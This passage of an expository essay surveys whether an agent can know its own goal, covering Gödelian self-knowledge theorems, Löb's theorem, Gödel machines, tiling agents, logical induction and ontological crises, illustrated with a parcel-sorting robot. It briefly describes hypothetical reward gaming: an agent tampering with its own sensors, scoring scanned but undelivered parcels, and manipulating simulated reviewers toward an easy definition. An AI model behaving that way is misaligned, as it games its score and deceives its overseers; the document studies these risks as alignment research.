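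Benacerraf's obstacle differs from that of Unit 7, the robot that did not know its own number. Suppose an engineer gives a reasoning robot another unit's program, which happens to be identical to its own. If the robot proves only truths, it cannot prove both that this program can do arithmetic and that the robot itself can prove everything the program proves. This holds even if the robot does not recognise the program as a copy of its own.

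In *Satan stultified* (reprinted 2003), Lucas made two objections to the view that a person is a machine but that no one can say which one. He argued that this tells the person nothing worth knowing. He also argued that the view is close to contradictory, because its defender says that some program represents the person although, for each particular program, there is an argument that it does not. Lucas thought his opponent would supply the premise that the program is consistent, because anyone who claims that a system T is equivalent to Lucas must grant that T is consistent. Lucas argued that he could then derive the Gödel sentence of T.

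This reply doesn't give Lucas an advantage over T, because if we assume for the sake of argument that T is consistent, both he and T can derive T's Gödel sentence. The charge of near-contradiction is also stronger than Gödel's argument supports. The argument shows that, for any given program, a person cannot be certain both that the program produces exactly what he knows and that it produces only truths, but it doesn't show that the program fails to represent him.

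### A formal theory of knowledge

Benacerraf suspected that his own argument still had a problem. In an appendix, he applied the diagonal lemma to the notion of what he could prove to construct a sentence D that is true exactly when he cannot prove D. If he could prove D, D would be true, so he could not prove it. Hence he cannot prove D. But D is equivalent to the claim that he cannot prove D, so this reasoning proves D. The principle that whatever he can prove is true therefore led to a contradiction without any assumption about machines.

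In the 1980s, the logician William Reinhardt studied the question in a formal theory that blocks this derivation. In the theory, Kφ means that the agent knows φ. The symbol K attaches to sentences, as "not" does, rather than to the numbers that code them, so the diagonal lemma doesn't apply to it directly. The theory adds axioms about K to those of Peano Arithmetic. Under these axioms, the agent knows every truth of pure logic and everything that follows from what it knows. Whatever it knows is true, and it knows that it knows it.

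Reinhardt distinguished three claims about such an agent. In these formulas, W_e is the set of sentences that program e lists, and "K = W_e" means the agent knows exactly the sentences in W_e.

| Claim | What it means | Compatible with the axioms? |
|---|---|---|
| ∃e (K = W_e) | Some program lists exactly what the agent knows. | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| K ∃e (K = W_e) | The agent knows that some program does this. | Yes (Carlson) |
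| ∃e K (K = W_e) | There is a particular program of which the agent knows this. | No (Reinhardt) |

Koellner suggests that confusing the last two claims has misled people into thinking they could prove that minds are not machines. An agent can know that it is some machine without knowing which one, just as someone can know that one of twenty robots dropped a parcel without knowing which robot did. On these axioms, Benacerraf's position does not lead to the contradiction that Lucas alleged.

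### Alexander's proof

The negative result has a short proof, which Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, sets out so that one assumption stands on its own. He identifies a machine with the list of sentences it would produce if someone asked it for everything it knows. The machine knows the axioms of Peano Arithmetic and basic logic, and if it knows φ → ψ and φ, it also knows ψ. It knows that it has these abilities. It also satisfies *factivity*:

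Kφ → φ, for every sentence φ.

So everything the machine knows is true. A machine that lists nothing is factive, because there is nothing on its list to be false. A machine that lists every sentence is not factive. A machine that lists exactly what follows from Peano Arithmetic is factive but doesn't know that it is, since factivity does not follow from those axioms. Two further properties concern what the machine knows about itself:

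- *Knowing that it is factive*: K(Kφ → φ), for every sentence φ.
- *Knowing its own code*: K(Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e), for every sentence φ and one fixed number e. (Here W_e contains the numbers of the sentences that program e lists.)

Suppose that a machine has both properties. The proof derives a contradiction in five steps.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence φ for which Peano Arithmetic proves φ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∉ W_e. So φ is true exactly when program e does not list it.
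2. Program e lists exactly what the machine knows, so Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e. Together with step 1, this gives Kφ ↔ ¬φ.
3. Suppose that φ is false. Then the machine knows φ, by step 2, and so φ is true, by factivity. This is impossible, so φ is true.
4. The machine can go through the same reasoning. It needs some axioms of arithmetic, which it knows, and the statement Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e, which it knows because it knows its code. It also needs the statement Kφ → φ, and this is the only point at which the proof uses the assumption that the machine knows it is factive. The machine therefore concludes φ, so Kφ holds.
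5. By step 2, Kφ implies that φ is false, which contradicts step 3.

Self-reference becomes possible again when a machine knows its own code. Although the diagonal lemma does not apply to K, it applies to W_e, and the machine knows that K and W_e coincide.

If the machine does not know that it is factive, the argument ends at step 3 without a contradiction. The sentence φ is true, but the machine doesn't know it. An outside observer who knows that the machine makes no mistakes can see that φ is true.

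### Machines that know one or the other

A factive machine can know that it is factive. Alexander gives a simple example of a machine that knows exactly what follows from the background axioms, including the axiom that the machine is factive. He then proves that everything the machine knows is true. Timothy Carlson proved a stronger result in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000). He confirmed Reinhardt's conjecture that an agent can consistently know both that it is factive and that it is some machine. The agent knows that some program lists its knowledge, but not which program.

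By contrast, Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs a machine that knows exactly which program it is but doesn't know that it never makes a mistake. The construction starts from arithmetic, the laws of knowledge and the statement "I know exactly what program n lists", with n to be chosen later. The machine may not take factivity, the principle that whatever it knows is true, as known. For each n, a program can list everything that follows from these starting points, and f(n) is the number of that program. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that for some n, program n and program f(n) list the same sentences. Alexander chooses this n and lets the machine know exactly those sentences. All the starting points, including the statement about program n, are then true, so the machine never makes a mistake.

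Adding factivity to the machine's axioms would not help. By the proof above, the axioms would then contradict one another, and the machine would list every sentence, including the false ones.

If this machine knows some sentence ψ, it also knows Kψ → ψ, because that follows from ψ by elementary logic. It lacks only a guarantee that covers every sentence in advance, including φ. Aldini, Fano and Graziani describe a machine that, in one specific case, knows both its own code and the factivity of its knowledge, so the theorem does not rule out every restricted form of this combination.

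A machine can know things about another machine that it cannot know about itself. Alexander reports that there are families of ranked machines in which each knows the exact code of all the others and knows that every machine ranked below it is factive, meaning that it is never wrong. In such a family, a higher-ranked Unit 8 could know both Unit 7's code and that Unit 7 is factive, although Unit 7 could not know both about itself. The ranking must not descend forever, so some machine has none below it that it could know to be factive.

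### What this means for a goal

The number e in Alexander's theorem identifies a program that lists *everything* the agent knows, but a goal may be much smaller than that. Suppose the robot with the score table also has a reasoning module of the kind Alexander describes. If the robot knows that it is factive, it cannot know which program lists all its knowledge, but it can still know that its table gives 1 point for putting a fragile parcel on the left belt. Infinitely many programs could contain the same table, so knowing the table doesn't identify the program. Alternatively, the robot could know its full code, including the table, but not know that everything it knows is true.

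This is consistent with the earlier result that a program can contain its own text. A robot that knows it is factive may print that text and inspect every line, but it cannot know, in the theorem's strict sense, that a program with this text lists exactly the sentences it knows. Even if an engineer who has checked the installation tells the robot so, and it has every reason to believe her, its belief is not knowledge in that sense.

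The theorem assumes an extremely idealised kind of knowledge. The agent knows every truth of logic, and Koellner points out that most of these contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. No robot meets this condition, but dropping it does little to avoid the contradiction, which needs only a short chain of reasoning about one sentence. A real robot with both kinds of knowledge could avoid the contradiction only by never completing that chain.

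The requirement that the agent know arithmetic is hard to avoid, even though a robot needs only addition to total its points for sorting parcels. Gödel's theorems don't apply to a system with addition alone, but such a system is too weak to express the general claim that a program lists exactly what the robot knows. A robot limited to it therefore could not state its own code in the sense the theorem requires.

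More importantly, Alexander's theorem concerns only sentences that the robot knows with certainty. It sets no upper limit on the probability that the robot may assign, given its evidence, to the claim that it runs a particular program and reasons reliably.

### Single outputs and universal claims

Gödel's theorems limit what an agent can prove about its goal, but the limit depends on the form of the statement. Suppose the robot proves things in a consistent system F that contains Peano Arithmetic, and take the statement "this subroutine returns 1 for a fragile parcel on the left belt". If it is true, the subroutine runs for a finite number of steps, and writing out these steps gives a proof. Koellner notes that Peano Arithmetic proves every true statement of this kind. If the subroutine returns 0, the same method disproves the statement. F might be unable to prove or disprove it only if the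 subroutine never returns anything.

By comparison, the statement "in every history I choose what U ranks highest" covers infinitely many cases over an unlimited working life. Here U is a utility function, and a program can check any one choice against it. A single bad choice would refute the statement. If the statement is true, F can confirm each choice separately but may have no proof that covers them all.

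An engineer could build such a case by having her robot check, before placing parcel number n, whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in F. If it does, the robot puts the parcel on the wrong belt. Otherwise it follows the score table. Since F is consistent, no such proof exists, and the robot places every parcel correctly. But F cannot prove this. F can prove that any proof of 0 = 1 in F would lead to a misplaced parcel, so if F could prove that the robot never misplaces one, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

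This is a real Gödelian limit on an agent that tries to prove what its goal is from its behaviour. The robot can still read its score table and the extra instruction about proofs. The limit disappears if the robot sorts only a fixed number of parcels, because a proof in F can then check them one by one. A stronger system that proves the consistency of F also proves that the robot always sorts correctly. For the ordinary robot, the short proof from the score table still covers every parcel.

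As noted earlier, "discovering one's goal" can mean having a correct description of it, recognising the description as one's own, or being certain of it. The results about codes restrict only certainty. Alexander's code-knowing machine has a correct description of itself and recognises it as its own, but it has no proof that its knowledge contains no errors. Carlson's agent has that assurance, so it cannot be certain which program lists its knowledge. It can still hold a correct and well-supported belief about which one it is.

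### A goal that involves all of the agent's reasoning

A defender of the Gödelian reading can object that a score table is too easy a case, because anyone can separate it from the rest of the robot. Suppose an agent's goal is to do whatever its own reasoning shows to be right. Many people might describe their deepest aim in similar words. As far as the agent can spell it out, this goal consists of the conclusions its reasoning reaches, rather than a table fixed in advance. To describe all of those conclusions, the agent needs the program that produces them.

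It may be impossible to isolate the part of the program that deals with action. Suppose the agent has promised to put parcel number n on the left belt if arithmetical statement number n is true, and on the right belt if it is false. Its conclusions about where parcels should go then depend on its conclusions about all of arithmetic. One of the parcels corresponds to Alexander's sentence φ. If the agent knows exactly which program it is, it cannot prove where that parcel should go, even though the left belt is correct.

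The second theorem also applies to this agent. If its conclusions are the theorems of a consistent system that contains arithmetic, the agent cannot prove that it will never conclude both that it should put a parcel on the left and that it should not. Proving this would amount to proving the system consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including both of these. The agent therefore cannot prove that its goal is free of contradiction.

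It hardly matters whether all of the parcel robot's beliefs about arithmetic are true, as long as it reads its table correctly. But if an agent aims at what is really right and relies on its reasoning to find it, any doubt about that reasoning is also a doubt about whether the agent is pursuing its goal. If such an agent knows exactly which program guides it, it cannot also know that this program always guides it correctly. This is the best argument that Gödel's theorems stand in the way of an agent discovering its own goal.

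The theorems still allow this agent to know the program that produces its conclusions, and to know and act on each conclusion it reaches. It may later adopt a stronger axiom that settles where the parcel for φ should go, although it then becomes an agent with a different code and a new unprovable sentence. It cannot prove, from within its present reasoning, that this reasoning will never mislead it.

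The trained sorting network doesn't derive an endless list of theorems, so it has no W_e to know. It may still look like an agent of this kind, because its goal, if it has one, is spread over the same weights as its skill at recognising parcels. But a proof that its arithmetic was consistent would not help it find that goal.

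## Knowing the goal but not being able to prove or compute what it requires

An agent may have its full utility function, know that the function is its own, and still be unable to work out which action scores highest. It then knows its goal but not what the goal requires. A faster computer or a true new axiom may be enough to solve this problem, but neither would reveal to the trained sorting network what its goal is.

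### A score that depends on an unproved statement

Suppose a robot's utility function is 1 if some unproved statement S of arithmetic is true and 0 if it is false. The robot may never learn its score, but it has no trouble deciding what to do. Nothing it does can change whether S is true, so every action scores the same.

The decision becomes hard once S affects the choice. Suppose a crate arrives, and the robot scores 1 if it sends the crate left and S is true, or if it sends the crate right and S is false. If S is Goldbach's conjecture and the conjecture is false, a search through the even numbers will eventually find a counterexample, and the robot can send the crate right. If the conjecture is true, the search never ends, so the robot needs a proof. Now let S be the statement that F, the system the robot uses for proofs, is consistent. If F is consistent, the robot scores 1 by sending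 the crate left, but by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove this in F.

The robot can still act sensibly without a proof. If it gives S a probability of 0.9, the left belt has an expected score of 0.9 and the right belt 0.1. If holding the crate back scores 0.95 for certain, the robot should hold it back. The difficulty is arriving at the 0.9, because standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from the axioms, including theorems that nobody has proved yet.

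### A score too long to compute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *indirect normativity* to mean specifying a goal through a process that would work out its content, instead of writing the content down. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version, where the utility of a possible world is how good a certain person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify the idea precisely. He believed his proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an agent pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

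In the depot, an engineer might write a program that models the manager's reasoning. The program takes a record of one year's work, lets the simulated manager think about it for a million years, and prints a score between 0 and 1. The robot's utility function is whatever this program computes. The robot has the whole program, including its data about the manager, so it needs no further observations to work out a record's score. But a single run would take longer than the robot will exist.

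Gödel's theorems don't cause this problem. The program stops, so the written-out steps of each run prove its output, but that proof is far too long to use. Sometimes a shorter argument gives part of the answer. For example, nobody could write out 7 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, but its last digit must be 1, because 7⁴ = 2,401 ends in 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ is a multiple of 4. Similarly, the robot may have good reason to believe that no amount of reflection would lead the manager to approve of smashing every parcel. It will find it harder to choose between two sensible arrangements of the belts.

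Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* excludes goals of this sort from its argument if they cripple the agent, such as when an agent takes five years each time it checks its goal. The objection is a good one for an agent that must finish the check before it acts. An agent that can work from estimates is better off, and it can also take steps that would help under almost any answer, such as getting a faster computer and avoiding irreversible damage.

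The LessWrong discussion *formalizing value extrapolation* raises a different problem. In the version it considers, the hypothetical process outputs a single number, which the agent tries to maximise. If the simulated people work out what the agent would do, the number depends on the agent's choice, even though no signal passes between them. One participant worried that the agent would exploit this dependence to make the simulated people choose a definition that is easy to maximise. The agent would then be following its goal exactly as written, and the mistake would be in what the engineers wrote.

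### Goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence

Armstrong's paper defends a version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal goal. He grants that the thesis is false if taken literally. One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel sentence of a more intelligent version of itself.

In this example, let F be the agent's present system and F⁺ the system of its more intelligent self, and suppose that F⁺ proves everything F proves. If F proved the Gödel sentence of F⁺, then F⁺ would prove it too, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So the agent cannot achieve its goal. If it becomes more intelligent, its goal then refers to a still more intelligent self, and it fails again.

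The agent can follow this argument and conclude that it cannot achieve its goal, as long as its better self is consistent and keeps the old theorems. If the better self were faster but accepted fewer axioms, the agent might succeed. For example, an agent that reasons in standard set theory can prove the Gödel sentence of Peano Arithmetic. The agent understands its goal in either case, but what the goal requires depends on the system its better self would use.

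Another of Armstrong's examples is an agent that wants to be an idiot. This agent easily knows what to do, but it would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong sets aside all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and defends the thesis for all others.

### Löb's theorem

Self-reference also enters when an agent with an ordinary goal relies on its own proofs. Suppose the parcel robot acts on whatever F proves. It would be natural for it to accept the principle that if F proves the left belt is best, then the left belt is best. In the notation of the previous section, with φ for the statement about the belt, this is Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 how little of this kind F can prove:

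If F proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then F proves φ.

F can therefore prove "if F proves φ, then φ" only if it already proves φ. If F could prove this for every sentence φ, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

To prove the theorem, suppose that F proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ for which F proves ψ ↔ (Prov(⌜ψ⌝) → φ).

1. F can work out what would follow if it proved ψ. It would then also prove Prov(⌜ψ⌝) → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. It would prove Prov(⌜ψ⌝) as well, by checking its own proof of ψ. These two together give φ. So F proves Prov(⌜ψ⌝) → Prov(⌜φ⌝).
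2. F also proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, by assumption. So F proves Prov(⌜ψ⌝) → φ.
3. This is equivalent to ψ, so F proves ψ.
4. F can check that proof, so it proves Prov(⌜ψ⌝). With step 2, this gives φ.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1, because "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that F is consistent. Alexander's theorem is closely related, because a machine that knows its own code can treat "I know φ" as "program e lists φ". Knowing that it is factive would then mean accepting "if program e lists φ, then φ" for every sentence φ.

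The robot could move to a stronger system that contains F and the principle for every proof in F. It would then trust its old proofs, but not proofs that use the added axioms.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed an agent that knows its goal and its own program about as well as an agent can. Its initial software contains an ordinary problem-solving routine and a program that searches for proofs. The search uses axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, and the utility function, which is typically the expected sum of rewards over the agent's remaining life. One sample axiom states that the total reward increases by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.

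The search produces pairs of a replacement program and an attempted proof. The machine switches to the replacement when the search finds a proof that switching now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is. It may replace any part of itself, including the proof search. Schmidhuber argues that this does not commit the machine to the first small improvement it finds, because "leaving the software as it is" includes continuing to search for something better.

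Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and that for some utility functions and environments it will never prove that any switch is worthwhile. He says this need not worry us, because humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. This is unconvincing because banks, with good reason, protect payments with encryption that nobody has proved secure. A machine that needs a proof before every change would miss many benefits that an agent relying on evidence could gain.

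The requirement may also rule out ordinary improvements. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a similar agent with a default action. An untrusted part of the agent suggests a different action, along with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent takes the suggested action only if the proof passes its check. The agent is essentially a Gödel machine if its default is to carry on as the same kind of agent.

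Suppose the agent considers a new version of itself that checks proofs in the same system but controls the arm faster. To approve it, the agent wants to argue that the new version will act only on proofs, and that whatever it proves about its actions will be true. By Löb's theorem, the agent cannot prove the second claim within its own system. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

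They add a problem specific to the Gödel machine, which must prove that switching programs is strictly better than staying as it is. To prove this, it needs an upper limit on how well it would do if it stayed the same. But the machine cannot prove its own axioms consistent. If they were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might later find a "proof" in favour of any program, including, by luck, the best one possible. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot use such a limit to prove that switching is better.

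The argument shows that a natural kind of proof fails, but not that a Gödel machine can never justify a change. If the machine can work out step by step what a replacement would do, it doesn't have to assume that the replacement's proofs are correct.

### Successors with the same goal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) introduced the general problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. An agent *tiles* if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, which then approve similar agents in turn. They found that the most straightforward way to formalise this runs into Gödel's and Löb's theorems.

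The robot could avoid the problem if it could predict every action of its successor, but then it would hardly need the successor. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they had good reason to believe it was trying to win because they understood how it searched through possible games. An agent has to reason about a more capable successor in similarly general terms, for example by showing that the successor will take only actions that the successor itself has proved safe. The agent still needs a reason to believe that what the successor proves is true.

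Giving the agent this trust as an axiom leads to bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed at some time and doesn't care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. They call this the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that reasons in standard set theory cannot trust its next version in this way, so it presses the button immediately.

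One way around the obstacle is to use a series of systems, each of which can prove that the proofs of the one below are reliable. An agent that begins with the seventh extension of standard set theory can approve a successor that uses the sixth, and so on, but the series runs out after seven rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares describe a series that never runs out. The agent can then trust its successors without end, but only about claims that some condition a program can check holds at every moment. "The robot has not destroyed the depot by time t" is such a condition. They show that this limited trust is enough for certain agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) proves a similar result for environments that can be described by diagrams of causes and effects with a particular structure. Fallenstein and Soares consider a fully satisfactory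 solution an open problem.

The robot still knows its own goal and its successor's, since it can compare the two score tables. But it cannot, in general, prove that the successor's reasoning will choose actions that score well by the table.

### Finite models

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thinks agents can avoid these problems by doing without infinity. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he argues that definitions of AI systems should use only finite sets, which he considers adequate because the universe is finite. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, he proposes that an agent model its environment with programs that have fixed-size arrays, no functions that call themselves, and only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they begin. Such programs always stop, so the halting problem does not arise for them.

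This is a good reply if the goal is finite. As an earlier section showed, a checker can in principle settle whether a program maximises the score over a fixed number of parcels. But some goals change if an engineer makes them finite. Suppose the crate belongs on the left only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. A robot that checks even numbers up to some limit N has a different utility function, which depends on whether there is a counterexample up to N. The two functions disagree if the smallest counterexample is larger than N.

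The reply also doesn't make it feasible to check a successor. The agent would have to work out in advance what the successor would do in every situation it could face, which general reasoning about successors was supposed to make unnecessary. Limiting the agent's computing power is not enough to avoid Löb's theorem if the agent reasons about its successor with ordinary arithmetic. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for agents with limited memory and processing speed, in which "provable" means provable within a certain length. This result doesn't refute Hibbard, who wants to restrict the logic as well as the computer. His agents avoid the theorem by giving up claims about all numbers or all future times. Because it is difficult to prove that an AI system is ethical, Hibbard also recommends estimating the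 probability that the system will fail and minimizing it.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

To estimate such probabilities, an agent needs a way to be uncertain about mathematics. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed one in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their method works like a betting market. Each day it sets prices between 0 and 1 for a finite number of statements, and each price serves as the statement's probability. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The traders are programs that must run reasonably fast. The prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

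Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain why the criterion refers to fast traders. A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who knew every mathematical truth could also take money from a sensible person who had not had time to work them all out. So it is more reasonable to require only that the agent's beliefs not be *easy* to exploit.

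A market that meets the criterion has to learn from mathematical patterns. Suppose a fast program can generate an endless list of calculations that all return 1. If the market kept pricing these results well below 1, a trader could buy shares in them and grow rich. The prices must therefore approach 1, and can do so before anyone has run the calculations. This could help the robot whose utility function takes too long to compute, because the robot could learn from shorter calculations of the same kind.

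The method also gives the robot with the crate a probability that F is consistent. If the market uses F as its axioms, F is consistent, and F doesn't prove its own inconsistency, then the price settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1. The criterion doesn't guarantee that this value is close to 1. But if a program can calculate a length limit from the date, the market's probability that proofs up to that length contain no contradiction approaches 1 over time.

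However, the robot never becomes certain where the crate belongs. Garrabrant and colleagues' guarantees also concern the long run, so they don't guarantee that a price will be accurate on the day the crate arrives. Demski and colleagues point out that a market's early prices can be almost anything, because it has had no time to compute better ones.

Probabilistic reasoning may also help an agent trust its successors. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But an agent can still trust itself too much. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do.

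Demski and colleagues sketch positive results for agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, which means taking the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation they would face. In their most realistic theorem, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it does not know exactly what it will do later. The theorem makes the strong assumptions that each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and cannot lead to further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

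They want to replace this assumption with the uncertain reasoning of logical induction, but have not yet found a version that works. An updateless agent uses its initial beliefs to decide what it would have committed to, and in logical induction those are the least reliable beliefs.

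## Working out what the goal refers to in the world

Suppose the depot gives the parcel robot a new score table with a single line, which awards 1 point for every parcel delivered. In the robot's model of the world, a parcel is one object with one location, and it counts as delivered when that location is the customer's address. The robot can print the table and this definition. It then learns that packers sometimes split a parcel into two boxes, that a driver can scan a parcel as delivered while it is still in the van, and that customers send parcels back. If one box of a split parcel has arrived and the other hasn't, the table doesn't determine how many points the robot gets. The robot knows its utility function but doesn't know what "parcel delivered" refers to in its updated picture of the world.

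### Carrying a utility function into a new model

An agent's *ontology* consists of the states and objects in its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls it an *ontological crisis* when an agent replaces its ontology but its utility function still refers to the old one. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and whose program defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms.

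An agent can avoid the crisis if its utility function scores only its sensor inputs, because the possible inputs stay the same when the model changes. But a robot that scored only its scanner readings would get the maximum score for scanning parcels in the van. De Blanc rejects this approach because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that.

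He works with models that have finitely many hidden states. The table Tˣ gives the probabilities of transitions between states under action x, and the table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The utility function U scores the states of the old model, O₀, but the agent needs scores for the states of the new model, O₁.

De Blanc's solution is a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The score of a new state s is then the average of the old scores:

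U′(s) = Σ φ(r | s) U(r), summed over the old states r.

The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should match their states nearly one to one. To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. The agent should be able to predict the result of an action in the new model by translating its current state into the old model, predicting the result there, and translating that back. In symbols, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction, and matching states should give similar sensor readings in the two models. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse prediction of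 the other. The best pair of maps has the smallest total divergence.

He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A search program that started from random maps and improved them step by step got stuck at several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave this map:

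| New square | Old square it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor scores 1 and every other square scores 0, so the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The map is still imperfect. For example, moving right from the middle square always takes the agent to square 4, but a prediction made through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only about 0.36.

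In the old corridor, "the right end" and "the fourth square" were the same place. De Blanc mentions, as a less plausible answer, that the agent might stand on the fourth square of the longer corridor, one step from the right end. His method favors the right end because the agent sees the same thing there as it did at the old right end.

When a goal has more than two scores, the map can add information that affects the agent's decisions. Suppose the old squares were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the map makes the new squares worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. Someone else might space the scores evenly, at 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. Both versions make squares further right more valuable, but they can lead to different decisions. Suppose the agent can choose between getting new square 2 for certain and tossing a coin between new squares 1 and 3. Under the mapped scores, square 2 is the better option,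 because it is worth 1 and the coin toss is worth about 0.75. With even steps, both options are worth 0.75. The old utility function doesn't determine which version is correct.

The method can also go wrong when the old definition was clear. Suppose the scanner in the robot's old model reads "delivered" only when a parcel is at the customer's address, but in the new model a parcel in the van can produce the same reading. Matching the sensor readings then pushes φ towards translating "scanned but still in the van" as "delivered", and the robot would earn a point without moving anything. The parcel's later behaviour might correct this, because a parcel in the van can still travel, but the correction isn't guaranteed.

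De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. He also suggests that, before switching the agent on, programmers could translate the utility function into every model the agent might adopt. The agent would then always have a score, but only because the programmers had settled every case in advance by choosing the translation method.

### Looking for the goal in a learned model

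De Blanc's agent starts from a model that its programmers understand. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, considers agents that must learn their model from experience, so the programmers can't write the utility function in terms of that model beforehand. He proposes that they supply a specification instead, such as a person's name, address and photograph. The agent learns a model, searches it for a structure that fits the specification, and computes its utility from the state of that structure.

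Hibbard chose this design to stop an agent from deceiving itself. An agent that scores its observations may find that the easiest way to get a high score is to tamper with its own sensors. In his main example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables. The agent can observe two of them, and it can overwrite what it observes. The utility function gives 1 point whenever a certain action variable equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

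At the start, the agent doesn't know what that phrase refers to. It watches the two visible variables repeat a seven-step sequence, with occasional random disturbances. Two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations, so they cannot account for a cycle of seven. And after the agent has overwritten its observations for a few steps, the sequence usually continues as if it had never stopped, so something in the environment must store the current position in the sequence. The simplest model that explains all this has a third variable, and the specification fits that variable. From then on, the agent tries to guess the third variable's value, and it leaves its sensors alone because overwriting them would make its guesses worse.

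This agent does discover what its goal refers to. It had the right description from the beginning, and exactly one thing in the world fitted it. Hibbard acknowledges that this need not happen, because the learned model might contain no unobserved variable or more than one. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. He thinks the approach suits agents designed for the physical world, because their designers know something about what is in it. He considers it impossible to define this kind of utility function for an environment nobody knows anything about.

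More learning helps when the agent's model is incomplete, but it does not help the parcel robot when an order is split across two boxes. The robot already knows where both boxes are, and its model includes both things "parcel" could mean, a single box or everything in the customer's order. The engineer could often have prevented this ambiguity with a more detailed specification, but only if she had thought of the case.

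### When nothing corresponds

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that the same difficulty affects human values. People care about things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are *latent variables*, which a person's model uses to explain what she sees and hears but which she doesn't observe directly. She cares about the variables' actual values, not only her estimates of them. For example, she wants her friends to be happy, not just to look happy to her.

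But a latent variable belongs to a particular model, and the world may contain nothing like it. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to really be happy, although there are no ghosts. The *pointers problem* is to say what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to the latent variables in an agent's model, if anything does, and what "corresponds" means. Wentworth is mainly concerned with an AI system that tries to help a person. The system may make bad predictions if it uses the person's model, but the things the person values may not be defined in a better one. An agent that has replaced its own model has a similar problem with the values of its earlier self.

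De Blanc's method of matching the models by their predictions cannot always solve this. Suppose the old model distinguishes happy ghosts from unhappy ones and the utility function scores them differently, but whether a ghost is happy has no effect on what the agent observes or on what happens next. Swapping the two kinds of ghost would leave all the predictions unchanged, so comparing predictions cannot determine which kind a new state corresponds to.

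The ghosts may not be a rare case, since Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, not among atoms and quarks. Still, many high-level concepts clearly correspond to something in the world. Wentworth points out that even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern we call a tree, because it could learn something about other trees by examining one.

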